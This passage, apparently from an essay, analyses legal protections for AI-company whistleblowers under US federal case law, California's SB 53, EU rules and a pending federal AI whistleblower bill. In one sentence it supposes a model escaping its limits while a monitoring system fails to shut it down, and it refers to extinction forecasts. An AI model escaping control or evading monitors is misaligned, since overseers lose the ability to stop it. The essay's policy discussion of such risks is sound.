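American law distinguishes whistleblowing by a government employee from a disagreement with the boss. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees, including an NRC inspector like Peck, but no one at OpenAI or Anthropic. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are revealing a violation of the law, gross mismanagement, serious waste of public money, misuse of official power, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

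John White worked with the colleges that taught courses at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 the Air Force introduced new quality standards for these colleges, according to GovExec's *Legal Briefs* (1999), and White criticised them. He lost after years of litigation. The Federal Circuit's *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) held that an employee who alleges gross mismanagement must reveal errors so serious that the agency's mistake is "not debatable among reasonable people". Reasonable people can defend strict quality standards for colleges, even if the standards are bad policy.

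That test excludes almost every honest difference of professional opinion. It has a sensible reason, which is that subordinates often lack information their managers have, as Federal Times' *Gross mismanagement or simple mistake how to tell the difference* (2014) points out. Without some limit, every overruled employee could claim protection. But the test would be dangerous if applied to safety, because an engineer would lose her protection as soon as one competent colleague disagreed with her, and competent colleagues nearly always disagree about rare disasters.

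The courts faced this problem when Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told a reporter that her force had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The Interior Department fired her. The board that hears federal employees' appeals applied the test from White's case and found that she had only disagreed with her superiors' considered judgments. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a warning of danger should instead be judged by how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. In 2011 the board ordered the department to reinstate her.

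If federal law covered the gas-heater engineer and she alleged gross mismanagement, her claim would probably fail because her colleagues have a respectable case for a risk of 1 in 10,000. If she instead reported a danger, she could point to as many as fifty deaths. The Federal Circuit (2017) describes the test of reasonable belief as whether a disinterested observer who knew what she knew could reasonably agree with her. She could pass that test even if her colleagues' view was also reasonable.

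Hubinger's forecast would meet these criteria less well, even though the harm is extinction, because it concerns the next decade and models that nobody has built yet. A report that a particular model had escaped its limits and that the monitoring system had failed to shut it down would fit the law much better. Employees who fear a distant catastrophe therefore have more protection if they report the specific failures that make them fear it.

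### California, Europe and the federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the companies that build the most advanced AI models from punishing a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Such an employee is protected even if the belief is wrong or a colleague disagrees with it.

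*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the act's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The 26 fire deaths that the regulator counted for the Pinto would not have qualified, even if they had all happened in one accident. The act also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A safety researcher may be covered while a pretraining researcher, who might see a danger first, is not.

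An employee can make a protected report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Evaluators and journalists are not on the list. If Korbak's only relevant disclosures were to METR, this part of the act would not have protected him.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of law if they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to breaches of its own rules. Those rules require companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a careless risk assessment can itself be a breach. An employee who could show that her company ignored a known danger would have more than a difference of opinion to report. The directive can also protect someone who goes straight to the press, for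 example if there are reasonable grounds to fear irreversible damage. It is uncertain how much these protections help staff who work in San Francisco.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people with authority inside the company. An employment contract could not take away their right to do so.

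The bill's wording about an appropriate response matters in honest disputes. A company that had investigated a concern, answered it and still disagreed could argue that it had responded appropriately, while one that had ignored the concern could not. This resembles the standard that seemed fairest in the Pinto case, which also depended on whether the company had a good answer. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

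The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but a vote to begin debating that bill failed in July by 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Grassley tried to speed up the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the elections they won, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres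 weighed heavily on their choice.

The bill would not have protected Korbak's or Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt. It might have protected the objections they made to OpenAI managers, if they reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a specific danger. To win, they would have had to show that those objections contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, which would have required telling a court or the Labor Department what sensitive information they had mishandled.
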